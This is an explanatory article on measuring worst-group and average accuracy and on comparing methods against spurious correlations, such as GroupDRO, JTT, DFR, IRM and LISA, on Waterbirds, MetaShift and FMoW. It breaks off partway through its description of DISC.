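# Worst-group accuracy and average accuracy on Waterbirds, MetaShift and FMoW: how methods against spurious correlations compare

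## Groups, averages and the worst group

An image classifier assigns labels such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to pictures. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on pictures not used in training. That average can be high even if the classifier often mislabels one kind of picture, such as waterbirds on land. To catch such failures, researchers sort the test pictures into groups, measure the accuracy on each group and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. Many training methods are designed to raise this figure, and researchers compare them on shared datasets, including Waterbirds (birds against land or water), MetaShift (cats and dogs in different surroundings) and FMoW (satellite images of buildings and land use in five world regions).

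A low worst-group accuracy often comes from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not causal and can fail at test time. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens in the scans of different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. In Waterbirds, the misleading feature is the background. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, in which about 95% of the training set's waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of its landbirds appear on land.

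### How ordinary training comes to rely on the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the mean loss over all n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is a picture, y is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not distinguish the bird from the background, so the model can use any feature that lowers the loss.

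The background greatly lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 4,555 show a bird on its usual background, so a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of them right. The bird predicts the label every time, but neural networks have a simplicity bias. Ye and colleagues describe this as a tendency to learn less complex patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as the shape and meaning of an object, even when both predict the label equally well. If the background is easier to learn, an ERM model relies more on it than on the bird.

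What this does to rare pictures is easier to see with groups. A group is a subset of the data on which researchers score accuracy separately, usually one label combined with one attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups in Waterbirds. (FMoW is an exception: its groups are the world regions, each containing many labels.) If group g has n_g training pictures and a mean loss of L_g, the quantity that ERM minimizes is

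$$L(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

An average over all pictures weights each group by its size. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 pictures of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land, so an improvement on the first group changes the average about 62 times as much as an equal improvement on the second.

Sagawa and colleagues found that this happens in two ways, depending on whether the network can fit all its training data. When they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a strong penalty on large parameters, ERM already did poorly on the small group during training. Average training accuracy was 97.6%, but accuracy was 35.7% on the worst training group and 21.3% on the worst test group. With the usual weak penalty, the same kind of network classified every training picture correctly, but its accuracy on new pictures was only 60.0% for the worst group,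 compared with 97.3% on average. Every group's loss is close to zero by the end of this training, so there is almost no error left to correct. The network has fitted its 56 waterbirds on land in some way that does not carry over to new ones, perhaps by memorizing them.

### Worst-group accuracy and three averages

Let acc_g be the share of test pictures in group g that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is then

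$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g}\, \mathrm{acc}_g$$

An average over the same groups needs weights, and the literature uses three sets of them:

$$\mathrm{Average} = \sum_{g} w_g\, \mathrm{acc}_g$$

- The **test-weighted average** takes each group's share of the test set as its weight. It equals the share of all test images classified correctly.
- The **adjusted average** takes each group's share of the training set.
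- The **group-balanced average** gives every group the same weight.

The first two hardly differ in many datasets, but they differ a lot in Waterbirds, as the table below shows. The image counts come from *Discover and Cure* (2023), which proposes one of the competing methods. The accuracies are invented for illustration.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
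| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 2,255 (38.9%) | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 2,255 (38.9%) | 85% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 642 (11.1%) | 64% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 642 (11.1%) | 96% |

Worst-group accuracy is 64%. The adjusted average, which weights each group by its training count, is (3,498 × 99 + 184 × 85 + 56 × 64 + 1,057 × 96) / 4,795, or about 97.4%. The test-weighted average, which uses test counts instead, is about 89.3%. The group-balanced average is 86.0%. The same test results therefore give averages that differ by up to 11.4 points.

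If the model got every waterbird on land wrong, the adjusted average would fall only to 96.6%, while the test-weighted average would fall to 82.2%. If a new method instead raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 64% to 90%, worst-group accuracy would rise only to 85%, because landbirds on water would then be the worst group.

Real results show the same pattern. In slides for a talk on their paper, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues give an ERM model's error rates as 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land, with an average error of 3%. The four rates average 3% only when weighted by each group's share of the training set, and with test-set shares the average is about 13%.

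Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because otherwise the rare groups would have had too few pictures to measure accurately. When they reported an average, they weighted each group by its share of the training set. This adjusted average estimates how the model would do on new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set. The test-weighted average estimates how it would do where the background carries no information about the bird. Both averages are sensible, but a table that mixes them is hard to read. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the training shares, while *DRoP* (2024), a paper on discarding training data, plots average accuracy both ways and calls the plain share of correct test images the more standard computation.

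In other cases, the reader has to guess how the average was weighted. For ERM on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 63.7% on the worst group and 97.0% on average, after searching over more settings than in the experiments above. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% and 90.7%. The two models are nearly level on the worst group but more than six points apart on average. Different weights would produce a gap of about that size and are probably the cause.

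The terms can also be misleading. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of methods, uses "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which is the third average above, not the second.

### New proportions and new attributes

The evenly split test set of Waterbirds contains the same four groups as the training set but in different proportions, which researchers call a subpopulation shift. WILDS, the benchmark collection that includes FMoW, distinguishes this from domain generalization, in which the training and test data come from separate domains. Yang and colleagues use a narrower term, attribute generalization, for cases where the test data contain attributes that are absent from the training data.

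Under a pure subpopulation shift, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. The classifier in the table would therefore score at least 64% on any mixture of the four groups, as long as the kind of pictures within each group did not change. For the same reason, minimizing the worst group's loss is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture. Sagawa and colleagues start from this equivalence.

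The guarantee does not hold when the test pictures contain attributes that are absent from training. In the version of MetaShift that *Discover and Cure* uses, the training pictures show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test pictures show both animals with shelves. A method that balances the training groups has no shelf pictures to balance. The adjusted average is undefined because both test groups have a training share of zero. Since the test pictures have only one attribute, the worst group is the class with the lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues use another version of MetaShift, in which every group occurs in training and the smallest has 196 pictures, so a reader cannot tell from the dataset's name alone which kind of shift a result concerns.

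FMoW falls in between. All five regions occur in training, but the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from after 2015 (*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, 2022). A model may do badly on a region because the training set had few images of it, or because the region changed between the two periods.

### What group labels are for

Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which record the group each image belongs to. These labels can also be used earlier, in training and in choosing a model on validation data.

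One use of group labels is in training. Unlike ERM, a method that uses the group label of every training picture can show the small groups more often, give them more weight, or track each group's loss separately.

Group labels are also used for model selection. A developer normally trains many versions of a model, with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty) and different stopping points, and keeps the version with the best score on a separate validation set. That score can be worst-group accuracy only if the validation set has group labels. Otherwise the developer has to use another score, such as accuracy on the worst class or average accuracy, though average accuracy is a poor guide for the reasons just given. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021) finds that group labels matter more for model selection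 than for training.

Even an ERM baseline may benefit from group labels. The 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues report for ERM comes from a model they stopped at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their plainly trained ERM model reached 60.0%, though a wider search over settings may explain some of the 63.7% model's advantage. Waterbirds also makes it unusually easy to select a model. Its validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data.

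A fair comparison has to account for which labels each method used. Yang and colleagues test their methods in three settings: with group labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, and for neither. They regard the last as the hardest and the most realistic. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also marks, in its results table, methods that use some of the validation set's group labels to learn sample weights or model parameters. Such a method needs no group labels on the training set, but it still trains on group labels, so comparing it directly with a method that uses them only for tuning would give it an unfair advantage.

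### What the number after ± means

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives different results, because training involves random choices, such as the initial values of some parameters and the order of the pictures. A number called the seed fixes these choices for one run. Papers therefore often report a mean and a margin over runs with several seeds. *Discover and Cure*, for instance, gives ERM's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift as 62.1 ± 4.8%, from three runs.

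The margin can be a standard deviation, which describes the spread between runs. For k runs with results x₁ to x_k and mean x̄, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The 4.8 can also be a standard error, s/√k, which describes the uncertainty of the mean and shrinks as the number of runs grows. With three runs, the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the standard error. If 4.8 is a standard deviation, the runs could have been 57.3, 62.1 and 66.9, and the standard error is 2.8. If 4.8 is a standard error, the standard deviation is 8.3, and the runs could have been 53.8, 62.1 and 70.4. The method would be less dependable in the second case, though three runs give only a rough estimate of either quantity.

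Yang and colleagues choose the hyperparameters first, then keep them fixed while they rerun with three seeds and report the standard deviation. The standard deviation therefore includes variation between seeds but not variation from the hyperparameter search.

A third kind of margin needs no repeated runs at all. Sagawa and colleagues print 63.7 (1.9) for ERM on Waterbirds and call the number in brackets a binomial standard deviation. It measures the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of pictures, and for an accuracy p on m pictures it is

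$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With p = 0.637 and the 642 test pictures of waterbirds on land, this gives the 1.9 points. If the test set had kept the training proportions, it would have had about 68 such pictures and a margin of nearly 6 points, so the even split made the estimate much more precise. The margin does not measure how much the result would change with another seed.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* later reports the same worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds, 63.7 ± 1.9%, but in a table that gives the margins as standard deviations over three random seeds. The average accuracy, 97.0 ± 0.2%, also matches the earlier paper exactly, as do both figures for upweighting, a method that gives rare groups more weight. Three new runs would be unlikely to reproduce all four figures. Most likely, the numbers were copied, and margins that reflected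 the size of the test set were mislabelled as variation between runs.

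## How the methods change training

Methods for raising worst-group accuracy change different parts of ordinary training. Upweighting, GroupDRO and JTT change how much each picture counts. DFR refits only the network's last layer after ordinary training. IRM and CORAL add a penalty to the loss. Mixup, LISA and DISC change the pictures.

Most of these methods should lower the adjusted average on Waterbirds, because a model that ignores the background loses a cue that usually helps in the training mixture. The test-weighted average should rise, since that cue doesn't help on the evenly split test set.

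The methods need different labels for training. Most of them also use group labels on the validation set for model selection.

| Method | What it changes | Extra labels used in fitting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | How often each group appears | Group of every training picture |
| GroupDRO | The weight of each group, step by step | Group of every training picture |
| JTT | The weight of pictures that a first model gets wrong | None |
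| DFR | The last layer | Group of each held-out picture |
| IRM, CORAL | The loss, through a penalty | Environment of every training picture |
| Standard augmentation, mixup | The pictures | None |
| LISA | Which pictures it mixes | Usually the attribute or domain of every training picture |
| DISC | The pictures, through generated images | None, except on Waterbirds |

### Upweighting

Upweighting multiplies the loss of each picture by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. The idea comes from importance weighting in statistics, which Sagawa and colleagues trace to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. The usual weight is w_g = n/n_g, the inverse of the group's share of the training set. It cancels the share by which ERM weights the group:

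$$\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, w_g\, L_g(\theta) = \sum_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

All four groups in Waterbirds then count equally. Sagawa and colleagues get the same effect by drawing pictures from each group with equal probability. In 4,795 draws, as many as in one ordinary epoch, each picture of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times on average, and each picture of a landbird on land about 0.3 times.

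Showing a network the same 56 pictures so often makes them easy to memorize. Once the network has fitted all its training data, every loss is close to zero, so weighting the losses has almost no effect. Upweighting therefore needs regularization or early stopping. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues found in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that upweighting performed worse as training continued on several datasets, so they also report results for models stopped at their best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

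Weighting groups equally does not guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups are harder to fit than others. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues found that upweighting gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight relative to the rest.

### GroupDRO

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the mean loss with the loss of the worst group:

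$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\max_{q}\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. Both sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Others had proposed this objective before, but Sagawa and colleagues found an existing training algorithm unstable in some settings. It picked out the single worst group at each step. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually, and each step works as follows:

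1. Choose a group g at random, with equal probability, and draw a picture from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the picture and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of ℓ, multiplied by q_g and the learning rate.

Suppose that all four group weights start at 0.25 and that η_q is 0.5. The losses here are invented. In the first step, the algorithm draws a picture of a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. Its group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^(0.5 × 2.0), or 0.680. The four weights now sum to 1.430, so dividing each by that sum gives 0.475 for this group and 0.175 for each of the others. The algorithm then multiplies the picture's gradient by 0.475.

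In the second step, the algorithm draws a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1. It multiplies the group's weight by e^(0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.05, which raises the weight only from 0.175 to 0.184. The weights now sum to 1.009, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column below. The algorithm then multiplies the second picture's gradient by its group's normalized weight, 0.182.

| Group | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
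|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.250 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| Landbird on land | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.182 |
| Landbird on water | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

A group's weight tends to grow relative to the others while its loss is higher. With a step size of zero, the weights would stay at 0.25 and the algorithm would amount to upweighting with equal group sampling. Sagawa and colleagues found that updating the weights added less than 5% to the running time.

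Researchers disagree about how much changing the weights during training can achieve. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) shows that, under certain conditions, the solution of such a min-max problem is also a point where the gradient of some fixed weighted average of the losses is zero. It concludes that min-max training cannot discover which features are stable if no fixed weighting can.

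Sagawa and colleagues reply that a stationary point need not be a minimum. In their toy example, which has two data points and a non-convex loss, the min-max solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimizing any fixed weighted average gives a worst loss of 1.0. For convex losses, suitable weights exist, but finding them requires solving the min-max problem. The example shows that GroupDRO can do better than fixed weights, but it doesn't address the wider objection that a model with a low loss on every training group may still use the spurious feature.

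#### Why GroupDRO needs regularization

If every training loss is zero, the largest group loss is zero too. The model is then optimal for both ERM and GroupDRO, the factor exp(η_q ℓ) equals 1, and neither the group weights nor the parameters change any further. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to fit all the training data, both methods reached a worst-group accuracy of only 41.1% on CelebA, a dataset of faces. They describe the two methods as doing equally badly on all their datasets, but on Waterbirds GroupDRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%. The group weights may have influenced which solution the network reached before the losses vanished.

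A much stronger penalty on large parameters keeps the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds. GroupDRO then classified 97.5% of the worst training group and 84.6% of the worst test group correctly. ERM reached only 21.3% on the worst test group under the same penalty, so regularization alone was not enough. With the penalty, the network had to make some errors, and the objective determined which groups they fell on. Stopping training after one epoch had a similar effect.

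Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and test than large ones. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}\left[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This raised worst-group accuracy by about six points and lowered the adjusted average by about three, because the model lost more accuracy on the large groups. With C = 4, the correction was too large.

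GroupDRO also depends on having sensible groups. If one group has noisier labels than the rest, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, and it can receive most of the training weight. Imperfect groups are less of a problem. On CelebA, where gender is spuriously linked to hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM.

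### JTT

Labelling the group of every training picture is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, introduced JTT as a way to do without these labels. It has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for T epochs, and collect the training pictures that it misclassifies in an error set E.
2. Train a second model on a training set in which each picture in E appears λ_up times and every other picture once.

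The second model minimizes

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

JTT relies on the fact that a network with limited training tends to fit the images where the spurious cue works and misclassify the others. The network may fit every training image and leave the error set empty if the first stage is too long, while its errors are only weakly related to the groups if the stage is too short. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results with 40 to 60 epochs in the first stage and worse results with fewer or more.

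The error set that JTT upweights can be reconstructed from the reported figures. On Waterbirds, it held roughly 260 pictures, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, about 70 landbirds on water and a handful of landbirds on land. If λ_up were 50, waterbirds on land would make up about 14% of the second training set instead of 1.2%.

More than half of JTT's error set, about 135 pictures, were waterbirds on water, where relying on the background gives the right label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer label. Removing these pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, while swapping each picture in the set for another from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work largely as a rough form of upweighting by group, and part of its benefit seems to come from balancing the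 two labels.

JTT needs no group labels on the training set, but it depends heavily on those in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the worst-group result on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 labelled images gave as good a result as the full set, but with half as many images the result dropped by more than ten points.

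Several related methods focus on pictures with high losses. CVaR DRO minimizes the mean loss of the worst fraction of the training pictures and reselects them at each step. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one and uses it to weight the training pictures. Liu and colleagues found that the selection in CVaR DRO shifted between groups and sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. JTT also did worse when they recomputed its error set every ten epochs, which suggests that keeping the set fixed helps.

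Across four datasets, JTT's average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each. Its second model is trained on a different mixture of pictures from the one used to weight the average. Difficult or mislabelled pictures from the large groups can also enter the error set, and repeating them many times may do harm. Setting λ_up to 1 turns JTT into ordinary training (ERM), so a developer can choose that setting if the validation set is large enough to show that upweighting does not help.

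### DFR

A classification network has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer, which combines them into a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ERM usually produces good features for the bird, but that the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

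They tested this by showing networks trained on Waterbirds the same kinds of bird on plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of an ERM model was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures but 93.7% on grey ones. Even a model trained without a single bird on an unusual background went from 38.4% to 94%. (Without backgrounds, the groups are just the two kinds of bird.)

Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, keeps the feature extractor e from ERM and replaces the last layer. The new layer W minimizes

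$$\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \hat D}\ell\big(W e(x),y\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

Here D̂ is a set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. Fitting the layer is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. The penalty matters because the network supplies more features than the balanced set has pictures. On Waterbirds, a balanced subset of the validation set has only 532 pictures. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They tune only the strength of the penalty, which they choose by splitting the validation set in half.

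DFR needs far fewer group labels than GroupDRO, but it still uses them for training. Retraining the last layer on the original training set works less well than using held-out data. This may be because the network has already fitted the training images, so their features separate the classes more cleanly than those of new images would.

Refitting the last layer cannot recover information that the feature extractor has lost. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which served as an easy, spurious cue, and the object to be classified in the bottom half. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images, refitting recovered nearly all the accuracy that was possible. It fell short when the digit always agreed with the label and the objects were cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than digits.

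Refitting also only partly corrected a different bias, the tendency of networks to classify objects by texture instead of shape. Refitting on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

Izmailov and colleagues also applied DFR to networks trained with either ERM or GroupDRO. Before DFR, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was more than 20 points higher than ERM's. Afterwards the two were about level, at 90.0% for GroupDRO and 91.1% for ERM. Across all their datasets, training for group robustness improved the result after DFR by at most one or two points. GroupDRO's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how the last layer weights the features.

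The new last layer is trained on data in which the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so it should give the background less weight and lower the adjusted average. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, the adjusted average on Waterbirds dropped by about four points.

### IRM

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, is meant for training data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cows that appear on grass in 80% of the pictures from one environment and 90% of those from another. The link between grass and cows varies, whereas the shape of a cow should be equally informative in both. IRM looks for a representation Φ of the pictures on which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment at once:

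$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

R_e is the mean loss in environment e. This is hard to solve, because checking the condition for any Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a simpler version, IRMv1, which fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

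$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The gradient measures how the loss in one environment would change if all the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero in every environment, no small rescaling would lower the loss in any of them.

The Colored MNIST test case shows how this can remove a spurious cue. The task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test environment, it agrees in only 10%.

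If the label, the colour and the digit class are each +1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error, a model that outputs c times the colour has a gradient of c² − 0.8c in one training environment and c² − 0.6c in the other. Only c = 0 makes both zero. The compromise c = 0.7 gives gradients of −0.07 and +0.07, so the penalty is 0.0098λ. If the model outputs c times the digit class, the gradient is c² − 0.5c in both environments, and c = 0.5 makes both zero. With a large enough λ, training therefore favours the digit over the colour.

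In the experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that used only the digit could not exceed 75% in either because some labels were wrong. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, and any model that ignored colour would have lost most of those points. IRM should lower average accuracy on data that resemble the training set whenever the cue it removes is useful there.

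#### Criticisms of IRM

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can fail on a problem almost identical to Colored MNIST. They reduce each picture to two values, its digit class and its colour. In their version, the digit class agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the colour agrees only 10% of the time in testing, the simplified version of IRM, which uses a fixed scalar classifier, has a higher loss (0.38) than ordinary training with ERM (0.28), while the full version of IRM has a lower one (0.18).

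This happens because each environment contributes only one condition, on the overall scale of the outputs. The failing model is slightly too confident when the digit and the colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in both training environments, so the penalty is zero even though the model uses the colour. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. They also find that IRM is very sensitive to random variation in finite samples.

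Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many environments IRM needs. They assume each image is a mixture of stable features and d_e unstable features, whose link to the label varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more than d_e environments. Otherwise, it relies on the unstable features, even with unlimited data. A typical benchmark has only a handful of environments, and images probably have far more unstable features than that.

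For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimize the penalized objective and look like the ideal predictor on the training data, yet act like ERM on pictures far enough from the training data. If the unstable links are reversed in those distant pictures, its accuracy is close to zero. The results extend to related penalties, such as the V-REx penalty, which uses the variance of the environments' losses.

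IRM also requires the environments to overlap. It compares how a given feature value relates to the label in different environments, which is impossible if the value occurs in only one of them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* treats the two backgrounds in Waterbirds as its domains. If these were also the environments for IRM, "land" would occur only in one and "water" only in the other, so a model that used the background could easily meet IRM's invariance condition. Using the four groups as environments would not help either, because each contains only one label, and always predicting that label would be optimal there.

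Before these criticisms appeared, Arjovsky and colleagues had said that their guarantee covered only the linear case and required many environments. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The nonlinear theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. The example by Kamath and colleagues counts against the simplified penalty, though full IRM does better than ERM in the same example. Their paper also gives other cases in which even full IRM chooses a worse predictor than it could.

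Later work has tried to relax IRM's requirements. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) assumes only that the label's conditional mean and variance are stable, not its whole conditional distribution. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses the nonlinear case. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns to divide the data into environments from auxiliary information when no division is given. These extensions do not fix the problems with the original IRMv1, which uses a simple gradient penalty.

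### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, comes from work by Sun and Saenko in 2016. It was designed for adapting a model from one domain to another, and it encourages the features to have similar covariances in both. With several environments, the objective is

$$\sum_e R_e+\lambda\sum_{e<e'}\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_e-C_{e'}\rVert_F^2$$

C_e is the covariance matrix of the d features in environment e. It records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The penalty sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of two environments' matrices. If hospitals use different scanners, for instance, the penalty can discourage features that vary much more in one hospital's scans than in another's.

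CORAL fails when useful features have different distributions across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection to matching feature distributions in general. In Waterbirds, for example, with the two backgrounds again as environments, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the training pictures on land and 85% of those on water. A perfect bird feature, equal to 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, would have a variance of 0.016 on land and 0.126 on water, so CORAL would penalize it. A background feature would have zero variance in each environment, so CORAL would not penalize it. Some implementations also match the means, which would penalize both features.

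Matching the features separately for each label avoids this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues note that such a method could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments. CORAL's penalty may raise average accuracy if it suppresses features peculiar to one environment, but it lowers average accuracy if it suppresses features that are useful in all of them.

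### Standard augmentation and mixup

Standard augmentation makes random changes that don't affect the label, such as cropping, mirroring or slightly recolouring a picture. It needs no group labels and makes memorization harder, because the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. According to *Discover and Cure*, this is why augmentation improved ERM's worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy should usually rise too if overfitting was a problem. But these changes don't break the link between the bird and the background, because a mirrored picture of a waterbird on water still shows both.

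Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, blends two pictures and their labels:

$$x_{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad y_{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The ratio λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution. Mixup reduces overfitting and can therefore improve average accuracy, but it may leave a spurious correlation in place. In Waterbirds, about 90% of random pairs consist of two birds on their usual backgrounds. A blend of 60% waterbird on water and 40% landbird on land has a label that is 60% waterbird and a background that is 60% water, so the background predicts the blended label as well as it predicted the original ones.

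### LISA

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* introduced LISA, which chooses the pairs so that mixing breaks the correlation. It does this in two ways:

- **Mixing within a label** combines pictures with the same label from different domains, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The label stays the same while the background changes.
- **Mixing within a domain** combines pictures from the same domain with different labels, such as a waterbird and a landbird that are both on land. The label changes while the background stays the same.

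At each training step, LISA randomly chooses whether to mix pictures with the same label or pictures from the same domain. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* uses each option half of the time on Waterbirds, and recommends mixing within labels more often when there are many domains or the spurious correlation is weak. On FMoW, LISA mixes pictures with the same label regardless of region, so that version does not need region labels.

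LISA's pairing also changes how often each group appears. LISA pairs every picture of a waterbird on water with one of a waterbird on land, and since there are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, it uses each of them many times. The table shows each group's resulting share in Waterbirds, calculated from the group sizes assuming that both pictures in a pair count equally on average.

| Group | Training set | Mixing within a label | Mixing within a domain | Test set |
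|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.4% | 37.1% | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.4% | 12.9% | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.6% | 37.1% | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.6% | 12.9% | 11.1% |

Mixing within a label gives almost the same proportions as the test set, apart from any benefit of blending. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) found on five datasets that much of the improvement from selective mixup had nothing to do with mixing and could also be achieved by simple resampling. Where mixing did help, combining it with resampling worked better still. The original paper attributed LISA's gains to cancelling out spurious correlations. Resampling also cancels them, so the two explanations are compatible, but the later paper shows that blending the images is often unnecessary.

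LISA should affect the averages on Waterbirds much as upweighting does, because it moves the training mixture away from the one used for the adjusted average. It can also strengthen spurious correlations. *Discover and Cure* reports that mixing within labels did this in a skin lesion dataset by adding to the large groups.

### DISC

*Discover and Cure* introduced DISC, which tries to identify spurious cues before acting on them. It starts with a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed", "bamboo" or "stripes", and 200 images of each, generated with Stable Diffusion. For each concept, it finds a direction in the network's feature space that separates images of that concept from those of other concepts.

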